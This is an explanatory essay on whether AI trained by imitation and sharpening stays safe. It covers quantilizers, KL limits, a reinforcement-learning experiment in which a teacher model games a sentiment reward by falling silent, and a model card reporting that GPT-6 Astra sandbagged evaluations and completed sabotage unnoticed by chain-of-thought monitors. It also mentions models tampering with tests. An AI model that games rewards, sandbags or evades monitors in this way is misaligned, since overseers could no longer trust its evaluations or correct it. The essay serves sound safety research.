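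These results don't count against the limit on strict sharpening, because every system had an outside check. They show that a system that learned from human data can outperform humans where a program can score the answer. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Tasks like wedding planning have no agreed score that could be used to train a system or to show that it had outperformed the best people.

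The October papers suggest that this divide also exists within mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but a reader has to judge whether it is explained well. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said "it would have gone straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor.

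## Is a system safe if it only sharpens human behaviour?

The systems that outperformed people in Go and mathematics all had an outside check on their answers. A developer could instead train a model to imitate people and then only sharpen it, accepting less capability in the hope of more safety. Three arguments support that hope.

One idea is that a system that only sharpens human behaviour cannot do what people cannot. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put a version of this idea in numerical form. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve a goal and picks one at random from the top few percent. It can do better than a typical person, but only through actions that people sometimes take.

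Another argument is that a system that predicts what trusted people would do, and then does it, should behave as if it shared their aims and scruples. Cohen and Hutter rely on this when they argue that pure imitators would not cause human extinction.

A system might also be safe because people can follow its reasoning step by step, so that they could notice a dangerous plan. The AI company Conjecture proposes building AI on this principle in *Cognitive Emulation*. It wants systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would assemble them from parts they understand and keep track of any part that works for reasons nobody knows.

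### How a quantilizer limits harm

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact definition. Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a, and let q be the top fraction that the quantilizer keeps. Each action above the cut-off gets a probability of D(a)/q, and each action below it gets zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever is left. So for every action,

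Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which can be zero but not negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a),

and the sum on the right is the expected harm from simply imitating people. With q = 0.01, expected harm can rise at most a hundredfold. If people cause a particular disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer causes it at most once in ten thousand.

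This bound doesn't depend on the goal, so it holds however badly the developers specified the goal. MIRI's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no mention of avoiding a crash. If people almost never trade in ways that cause crashes, a quantilizer will rarely do so either, even when a crash would be very profitable.

Taylor also proved that if the developers know only that people's actions do limited harm on average, no strategy has better guaranteed performance than a quantilizer. A strategy that sometimes takes an action people never take has no guarantee, because the data contains no information about how bad that action is.

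The guarantee weakens when actions can also have benefits that the goal leaves out. The hidden harms and benefits of people's actions might cancel on average, but the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. Carey proves that if an action's hidden benefit can be as large as c, the guaranteed performance falls by a further c · (1 − q)/q, which is 99c when q is 0.01. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

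MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system with q = 0.1 makes a new choice each day, it can make a particular ten-day sequence of actions up to 10^10 times as likely as it was among people. If the system instead chose one ten-day plan from the top tenth of human plans, the factor would stay at ten, but a developer would need to know how likely people are to follow each complete plan.

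Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the reward for a hopping robot measured how far it leaned forward, and a program that maximised this reward made the robot lean until it fell over. Quantilizers beat reward maximisers on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. The results therefore don't follow the theory closely.

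*Explained Simply*, an informal account of the idea, recommends a simple substitute for a quantilizer in language models, which is to draw N actions and keep the best. An action with probability p appears among N draws with probability at most N · p, so this method, like a quantilizer with q = 1/N, makes no action more than N times as likely. Training a network to act this way without drawing N actions each time is harder. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called it an open problem.

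### Sharpening has no fixed multiplier

A developer chooses a quantilizer's cap in advance. With strict sharpening, the base model determines how far an answer's probability can rise. As the model approaches giving its top answer y* every time, the density ratio at that answer approaches

1 / π_base(y* | x),

and the average of this quantity over prompts is the coverage coefficient. Huang and colleagues prove that the coefficient also limits the average density ratio of an ideally trained model over the answers it gives. This is a real limit, but for long answers it can be enormous.

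An extreme example shows how this could matter for safety. Suppose a model's harmless replies to some request are spread evenly over a trillion wordings, each with a probability of about one in a trillion. The model also has one harmful reply with a probability of one in a million, which makes it the most probable single reply. Ideal training on the self-reward with β = 1 squares these probabilities and rescales them, raising the chance of harm from one in a million to one half. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could not raise that chance above one in ten thousand.

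One round of best-of-N selection can make an output at most N times more likely, but these caps multiply over repeated rounds. If each new model exactly learns the distribution of the selected outputs, ten rounds of best-of-8 are equivalent to choosing the best of 8^10 draws from the original model. The table applies this to the example.

| Rounds of best-of-8 | Largest possible increase in any answer's probability | Chance of the harmful reply |
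|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.0008% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 262,144 | 23% |
| 7 | about 2.1 million | 88% |
| 10 | about 1.07 billion | nearly 100% |

Real training is less exact, which helps. In the first round, the chance of the harmful reply appearing anywhere in a thousand batches of eight draws would be less than 1%, and a model can't learn from a reply that never comes up. Scoring replies by meaning rather than wording would also help, because the harmless replies would then be counted together.

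More often, sharpening should make rare harms rarer. If one harmless reply has a probability of 0.9 and the harmful one has a probability of one in a million, squaring the probabilities reduces the chance of harm to about one in a trillion. A quantilizer might do worse here if the harmful reply scored well on its goal. But sharpening's effect on harm depends on how the base model ranks whole texts, and nobody can inspect that ranking in full.

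When a model is trained on an outside reward, a KL penalty can put a fixed cap on how much any answer's probability rises. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives an exponential reweighting that, for a reward between 0 and 1, can raise no answer's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. That factor is about 148 when β is 0.2. The cap disappears when the reward is the model's own log-probability, because a log-probability has no lower limit.

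### A prediction of a person is not the person

The argument from motives assumes that the system imitates trusted people well, but developers only have a model fitted to what those people did. Cohen and Hutter answer several arguments that such a model could become dangerous on its own. One, which they trace to Yudkowsky, is that a very good predictor may need an internal part that decides what to pay attention to. That part would have the goal of accurate prediction and might seek control over humanity to achieve it.

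Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only ever have affected things inside the computation, before any output appeared. The simplest account of its own influence would therefore leave out the outside world, so the part would have no reason to plan for effects there. This seems plausible, but it depends on advanced predictors favouring the simpler account, which is hard to test today.

Further training on a reward brings a more definite problem, because the KL penalty that developers often rely on is meant to keep the system close to the imitator rather than to the trusted person. If they could measure the distance from the person instead, the penalty would give a strong guarantee, since a system that sometimes does what the person never does has infinite KL divergence from that person.

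The guarantee doesn't carry over to an imitator. Suppose the person never presses a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time because of uncertainty about what the person would do. The imitator is an excellent match by the usual training measure, with a divergence of 0.01. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But the system's divergence from the person, which is measured in the opposite direction, is infinite because the system sometimes presses a button the person never does.

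A KL limit also constrains only an average, not the worst case. A divergence of one nat (the unit for natural logarithms) can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to about 9.5%. A quantilizer that keeps the top 37% of actions stays within the same divergence, but it can multiply that probability by at most about 2.7.

Cohen and colleagues prove that these gaps can be large enough to matter. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe how the person acts. The initial weight halves with each extra bit of program length, and the imitator then updates the weights based on what the person does.

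For any program that has predicted the person well, there is a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened, and from then on predicts the actions that earn nearly the maximum reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs because their predictions have been identical so far. If the variant is Δ bits longer, it keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The imitator must therefore assign some probability to a sudden switch to reward-seeking, even if the person would never behave that way.

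An agent trained on the reward can exploit that probability. Once E occurs, it can seek reward for the rest of its life at a total KL divergence of at most Δ bits, where

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d.

Here K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the reward, E is the event, v is the reward level the agent aims for, and ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for planning and does not depend on how long the agent runs. If Δ is 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of roughly one in a million, and a lifetime budget of 20 bits (about 14 nats) is enough to make the switch certain.

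More data on human behaviour barely helps. As the record grows, simple events that have never happened become harder to find, so K(E) rises. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

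### The silent teacher

To see whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. One copy played a student in a conversation. They trained another copy by reinforcement learning to play the teacher, and rewarded it more when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. They capped the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

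With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then usually replied with empty messages too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. It used most of its 20 nats at the start, because after a few empty turns from both sides, the original model also predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher managed this only some of the time.

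GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat teacher's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time. In longer conversations, the 20-nat teacher was silent in a larger share of its turns, even though the added length lowered the average divergence per token.

With a budget of 10 nats, training can make a model always do something that the original model would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the trained teacher was much closer to the model of human text than to human text itself.

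The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a predictor can allow simple behaviour that people rarely show, and that training can exploit this. According to the theorem, reward-seeking plans are also easy to describe, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this. The teacher's silence was simple for other reasons, and it is very different from an agent seizing control of its own reward.

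The result is also relevant to strict sharpening, although the researchers did not test that. Suppose each token of an ordinary 200-token conversation lowers its log-probability by two nats, or 400 in total, while falling silent lowers it by 20 at the start and little afterwards. The silent conversation is far more probable than any particular ordinary one, like the stock reply among a trillion wordings. A model sharpened on the log-probability of whole conversations might therefore fall silent even without a sentiment reward.

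### Asking for help instead

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator, which Cohen and Hutter had developed with Neel Nanda in their 2022 paper. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it, instead of averaging the models. If three plausible models give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and zero, the imitator gives it zero. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help.

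If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. Any system within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore also within that budget of the person. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator asks less often as it learns. The sum over all time of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite, so they must tend toward zero. But nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic problems. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible ones, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, since the group might miss a possibility that matters. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could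 limit a system's abilities.

### When the theorem may not apply

The theorem proves that a reward-seeking policy exists within a small KL budget, but not that training will find it. An agent too weak to recognise that it could take control of its reward cannot plan to do so, and the policy is harmful only if the highest rewards require doing something bad. An agent rewarded only for its current answer also has much less reason to seek lasting control than one whose rewards add up over years.

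A tight enough budget would also rule the policy out. Developers would have to guess how tight that is, because nobody can compute Δ exactly: no program can find the length of the shortest program for every possible output. A budget that rules out every reward-seeking policy might leave little room for useful training.

The imitator in the theorem is also an ideal that no computer can run. A trained network might give sudden changes of behaviour more probability than the theorem requires, or much less if its training favours models in which people act consistently. The silent teacher suggests that a real network gives some simple behaviours substantial probability, but one task with one base model can't establish how general this is.

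Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation is compatible with all of this. An imitator that assigns a catastrophic plan a one-in-a-billion probability will almost never carry it out. The danger comes from adding a process that searches for high reward and raises the probability of whatever it finds.

### Do traits grow when a model learns from itself?

Repeated self-training might also strengthen a trait gradually, without any search for reward. If a model flatters users slightly in its answers, and its successor learns from those answers, the successor might flatter users more.

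Researchers tested this in 2026 with small and medium-sized open models. They gave each model one of seven traits by training it on examples, then repeatedly trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest model's output. The traits included flattery, misanthropy, general misalignment, superstitious optimism and mystical bliss. Another language model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points and stayed up after the fourth cycle.

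Traits mostly faded or stayed the same. They were amplified in only 12 of the 270 trials (about 4%) that trained models on free-form documents. The amplification was fragile. In one series, a 32-billion-parameter model became more misaligned with certain amounts of training data, but with slightly more data its misalignment fell almost to its original level.

This is roughly what one would expect without selection. A model that learns to reproduce its own answers at exactly the rates it already gives them does not change. Sampling errors can strengthen or weaken a trait, but they don't consistently favour one direction. Strict sharpening does involve selection, so these trials provide little evidence about what would happen if developers kept only the highest-scoring answers each time.

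Amplification was reliable in one set-up that did use selection. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour one over the other. In every pair, they favoured the latest model's answer over the original model's, and each round continued training from the latest model. The bliss trait rose steadily until it levelled off, and flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism also grew. When the researchers restarted from the original model each round, the effect almost vanished.

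Amplified models also tended to become less coherent. One optimistic model ended up writing only clovers and sparkle emojis. Developers would notice such a model and not release it, which offers some protection, but less against the DPO models, which stayed more coherent. The trials used only 12 test prompts per trait, and the researchers could not run them on the largest models. In deployment, users who consistently prefer flattery could put similar pressure on a model, although that would be outside feedback rather than pure sharpening.

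### Which arguments survive pure sharpening?

The strongest argument that such a system is safe concerns its motives. If most people in the data would refuse to help poison a reservoir, the model's most likely answers to such a request are probably refusals, and sharpening makes refusals more common. Strict sharpening also adds no goal in the outside world. It scores each answer by its probability under the base model, and taking control of a computer or a government would not raise that probability.

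Cohen and Hutter's own version of the argument no longer applies as stated, though, because it relies on training that pushes a system toward being indistinguishable from people, and a system that always gives the most likely answer is easy to tell from a person. The argument is also weak in situations nobody has faced. For example, no one has ever had total control over humanity, so there is no record of what most people would do with it.

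Sharpening alone doesn't show that a system can do only what people can. A sharpened system can usually give an answer that the base model would almost never write, and pooled human data may already contain answers better than any individual's. A developer can restore a quantilizer's guarantee by limiting total selection. For example, two rounds of best-of-8 multiply any answer's probability by at most 64, which is within the cap of 100 for q = 0.01. This only limits how far the system departs from the base model, so the developer still has to show that the base model rarely does anything worse than people do.

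Sharpening is no reason to think that people can follow a system's reasoning. A language model's internal computation is as hard to understand after sharpening as before. Its written reasoning may stay readable, since text that is likely under a model of human writing tends to look like human writing. But the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and sharpening on log-probability favours short answers that leave steps out.

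For this reason, Conjecture proposes building AI component by component instead of relying on a single large model. It would use language models sparingly, each for a specific and predictable task. Conjecture distinguishes these systems from simulations of human brains, which people might trust because they trust the copying process, but which would still be black boxes. The company has published few technical details, so it is hard to judge whether engineers could build a capable system this way.

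Even a system that people fully understood would be only as safe as the human behaviour it reproduced. Conjecture claims only that society has long experience of managing human abilities, not that people are reliably good. A commenter on the proposal disputed even this, pointing out that people have not learned to stop corporations, including AI companies, from racing each other into danger.

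## How do the safety arguments change if training can leave human behaviour?

Developers rarely use sharpening alone. When they also reward a model for passing an outside check, training can favour behaviour that no demonstrator showed. This weakens, in different ways, the arguments that a model is safe because its capability is limited, because it has human motives, or because people can read its reasoning.

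### Capability and motives under an outside reward

The capability argument weakens the most. A quantilizer limits harm by never multiplying an action's probability by more than a fixed factor. Ideal training against a verifier multiplies the probability of each accepted answer by 1/s, where s is the base model's chance of producing an accepted answer. This factor is therefore largest for the rarest successes, which include any answers beyond human ability. The capability argument may still hold in areas the reward doesn't cover. A model trained with a proof checker might stay near human level at negotiating, but no theorem limits how far its new skills transfer, so developers have to measure the transfer.

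More of the argument from motives still holds, because ideal training on a verdict keeps accepted answers in the same proportions as in the base model. Suppose a base model gets a program past its tests honestly in 10% of attempts and by tampering with the tests in 0.1%. After ideal training, it succeeds honestly 99% of the time. If the problem is so hard that honest success comes once in a million attempts, and tampering stays at 0.1%, the trained model tampers 99.9% of the time. Human scruples in the data still make tampering rarer, but they protect least on the problems that people find hardest.

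Steven Byrnes gives a simpler example. Suppose a Pac-Man program first learns from human players who are all kind to the ghosts, and then trains on the game's score. He expects the program to stop being kind very quickly, since eating ghosts earns points.

### Can a system imitate learning?

Byrnes used the Pac-Man example in a 2025 exchange with Cole Wyeth, who had developed a safety plan with Abram Demski. In the plan, a trusted person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI system, under rules meant to keep bad advice from doing harm. Developers train a new system to imitate the pair, and that system replaces the person in the next round. Wyeth relies on Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe. He put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 25% even if everything is done right.

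Byrnes objected that imitation captures only a snapshot of a person. People also work things out over weeks and months, and he thinks a system trained purely to imitate them would lose that ability in the first round. Developers could add open-ended learning to restore it, but the system would then be only partly an imitator. Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply, and developers would need a separate reason to think the added learning left the system's motives intact.

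Wyeth proposed training a system only to imitate people, using better algorithms that copy them faithfully over long periods, including how they learn. He thought that today's models are poor agents because they learn too little from their context, and that a fix for this should mostly work for imitators too. He granted that someone might find a fix that doesn't work for imitators.

As a test case, Byrnes suggested training AlphaZero at chess by self-play and stopping when it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A transformer would then be trained on the full record of AlphaZero's improvement from beginner to 2500, and its weights would be frozen. If the transformer has learned how AlphaZero learns, it should be able to continue to about 3500, as AlphaZero would with millions more games. A player rated 3500 is expected to score about 99.7% against one rated 2500. Byrnes was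 confident that the transformer would fail because, he argued, it is easy to copy how AlphaZero plays at 2500 but hard to copy the process that improves it further.

Wyeth at first agreed, then explained that he had been thinking of current methods. He expected a future imitator to succeed if it had the same simulator and could play about as many games as AlphaZero. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, sketched how a language model might do something similar in Go by writing out board positions with estimates of who was winning, exploring likely continuations, and correcting the estimates. About 200 positions would fit in a context of 200,000 tokens. But Gwern's model would also update its weights as it went, which the test's rules don't allow. Byrnes did not particularly object to the sketch, since his point was that something has to update the weights.

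Wyeth's conditions also bring back an outside check, in the form of game results. A system that plays millions of games and adjusts to the results is learning from them, even if its developers trained it only to imitate. Its play at a rating of 3500 would be evidence of what wins at chess, and it couldn't be compared with human play at that level because no human has ever reached it.

A similar problem arises for a perfect imitation of human learning. In a later discussion, Byrnes asked why Wyeth's plan needed advisors if developers could run a million copies of an imitated person, "Joe", at 100 times human speed. Wyeth answered that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that nobody knows what the right behaviour would be because no human has lived that long. At that speed, Joe would have 1,000 years of experience after ten years, and developers would have little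 evidence from human lives about what he might do.

### The linear algebra test

In March 2026, Byrnes gave a general argument that imitation can't teach a model continual learning. He uses the term to mean building new concepts on top of one another, as people do over a 20-year career, which takes more than keeping track of extra information. AlphaZero does this by changing its weights over millions of steps. An imitator with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effects of those changes in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a text.

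An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could reproduce the result of millions of steps of learning. Byrnes thinks a real transformer can't, because it would have to contain a working copy of a different learning algorithm. In his view, the only practical way to find out where those steps lead is to carry them out. If he is right, the improvement comes from that learning and not from imitation.

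Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context, but its weights don't change. He predicts that it could not develop the subject further or answer hard questions that the books don't answer. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and the model processes every sentence with the same weights. A student would spend months with the same books, and her brain would change until the sentences made sense.

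Another researcher replied that a model could learn through written notes. It could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation and read it back. The stored results of reading it would then serve later tokens much as updated weights would. Reinforcement learning could teach the model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, and to try another when one doesn't help. This researcher agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but suggested that a system might automate AI research without learning concepts this deeply, because many of the necessary concepts already exist.

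Byrnes answered that the notes only make the textbook longer. However good they are, the model has to make sense of them from scratch each time it produces a token.

Even if notes work, they may not solve the problem for a purely imitative design. The researcher who proposed them doubted that pretraining alone would teach a model to use them this way and expected reinforcement learning to do it. That would mean rewarding the model for solving problems, and Wyeth's plan tries to avoid that kind of training.

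### Serial depth

The dispute depends largely on serial depth, the number of steps a model can perform one after another, each using the result of the last. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers. While processing one token, layer 40 can use what layer 39 computed about earlier tokens, but not what layer 90 computed about them. A model with 100 layers can therefore perform at most about 100 dependent steps in a single pass, however long the context is.

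A model can get around this limit by writing. The top layer's result determines the next token, which then enters at the bottom layer. Over T tokens, a model with L layers can perform up to L × T steps in sequence, or 100,000 steps for 1,000 tokens and 100 layers. But the top layer can pass information back to the bottom only through one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer's full result is a list of thousands of numbers.

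Both sides accept this description. Byrnes thinks some ideas, such as eigenvectors, require more dependent steps than one pass allows, so no text could convey them to a model that lacks the earlier concepts. His opponents think well-chosen text could make each idea quick enough to grasp.

If text is too narrow a channel for learning new concepts, a different architecture could relax that limit. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article about Astra's design, describes looped transformers, which run a block of layers several times on its own output before producing any text. OpenAI has used the method in part of GPT-6 Astra. Looping adds steps of computation before each token without putting the intermediate results into words, so people can't read those results. Looping therefore weakens the safety argument that relies on people reading the model's reasoning.

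Byrnes says that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. A convincing version would compare three copies of the same model. The first would have only the textbooks in its context, the second could also write unlimited notes, and the third would update its weights by training on the textbooks. The questions would require anywhere from one new concept to many, each built on the last. If Byrnes is right, notes should stop helping beyond some number of concepts, while the third copy still succeeds. If the reply to him is right, longer notes should keep extending what the second copy can do.

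Removing linear algebra would also remove much of physics, statistics and computer science, which might weaken the model in other ways. Using an invented branch of mathematics with equally long chains of concepts would avoid this problem.

A smaller experiment would test whether a network can learn to learn by imitation. Researchers would record a program as it learns, end the record before the program reaches its best performance, train a network on that record, and see whether the network goes on to do better than anything it had seen. Byrnes proposed this after commenters cited papers claiming that networks can learn this way, none of which convinced him. One commenter reported a small positive result, in which a network imitated a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds and then kept learning until round 100. That rule is short and never changes, so the result is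 weak evidence about whether a network could imitate years of human study.

### What Astra's written reasoning shows

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Companies monitor these steps for signs of misbehaviour. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

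OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

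OpenAI also rates Astra as better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. But to the extent that these flags depend on reading the chain of thought, weaker monitoring could explain part of the drop.

These findings are poor evidence that Astra no longer reasons like a human, because a model can become harder to monitor without using any method or concept that people lack. A person who doesn't write down incriminating thoughts is hard to monitor but still thinks like a person. A model can also become harder to monitor because it writes less, or because its architecture does more computation between words.

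Shorter reasoning probably doesn't fully explain Astra's lower monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Looping may contribute, but OpenAI researchers told critics they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. To find out whether outside rewards are responsible, researchers would need to compare models with the same architecture and pretraining but different amounts of reward-based training.

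A model's reasoning can also become unfamiliar to people while every step stays readable. A proof checker can confirm each line of a very long formal proof even if no mathematician has grasped its main ideas. Monitoring the text would catch a plan the model states openly, but people might miss one that depends on ideas they don't have.

The argument from legibility therefore depends on a measurement that developers have to repeat for each model. Legibility could also get worse for commercial reasons. Kahn reports that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't.

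### What developers could fall back on

Developers who want to keep some of the original safety case could limit training in several ways.

| Fallback | What it guarantees | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at imitation | No reward pulls the system away from human behaviour | Gives up search for better answers and, if Byrnes is right, open-ended learning |
| Allow only self-reward | Training favours no result in the outside world | Adds no new information, and can entrench errors or make a rare output common |
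| Cap the total density ratio | No behaviour becomes more than C times as likely as under the base model | Keeps very rare good answers rare |
| Restrict verifiers to narrow domains | The reward covers only tasks with a dependable check | Gives up many useful tasks, and leaves effects on other behaviour unknown |
| Re-evaluate after each round | No advance guarantee, only evidence about the current model | Takes time and money, and the evidence expires with the next update |

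A cap C on the density ratio creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Raising a good answer's probability from s to one half requires C to be at least 1/(2s). A harmful behaviour with base probability p could then reach a probability of p/(2s). If the good answer appears once in a million attempts and the harmful behaviour once in a billion, C must be at least 500,000, and at that value the chance of harm could reach 0.05%. If both appear once in a million attempts, the chance of harm could reach one half. The cap is therefore useful only when the harm is far rarer than the success developers want. Showing by sampling that a behaviour occurs less than once in a billion attempts would take about three billion samples in which it never occurs.

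If verifiers are restricted to mathematics, for example, training never rewards an action outside mathematics, but it still changes the weights that produce the model's other behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a network has no barrier between the weights that encode its safety training and those that encode its abilities, so new learning can overwrite restraint the network learned earlier.

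OpenAI already evaluates models such as Astra before allowing internal use, and blocks those that fail. Evaluation gives stronger assurance when combined with a cap on how much more likely each round of training can make any behaviour. Without a cap, clean results for one model place no limit on how often the next behaves harmfully. If 10,000 tests find no harmful behaviour, developers can be 95% confident that the rate in similar situations is below about 0.03%. If the next round can make any behaviour at most eight times as likely, the next model's rate in those situations should be below about 0.24%, even before anyone tests it.

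A model might deliberately do badly on evaluations, and more tests can't remove this weakness. Astra did so undetected when testers prompted it to, so lower monitorability also makes evaluations less trustworthy. The Oxford initiative adds that frequent evaluation can become part of training, so that a model learns to pass the tests rather than to be safe.

The problem would be harder if models kept learning after release. Leading systems did not yet do this at scale when the initiative wrote in January 2026. The initiative gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many have legitimate reasons. If the assistant learns to satisfy them, it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that was evaluated,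 logging what it learns, keeping safety behaviour in separate components, and monitoring it continuously, but considers none of these measures fully developed.

### Same data, different systems

A safety case for a pure imitator can rest mainly on its data and on how accurately the model imitates the people in that data. After further training, that argument no longer works, because the same data can lead to very different systems. Mittal and colleagues saw this when they changed only the reward. In the experiments on personality traits, the result also depended on whether each round continued from the latest model or restarted from the original.

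A safety claim therefore has to describe the reward, including what it wrongly accepts. It also has to state how many rounds the training loop runs, which model each round starts from, and how closely training keeps the model to its base. If the model keeps learning after release, its users become part of that loop. The coding assistant's reward is its users' reactions, which no developer can list in advance.
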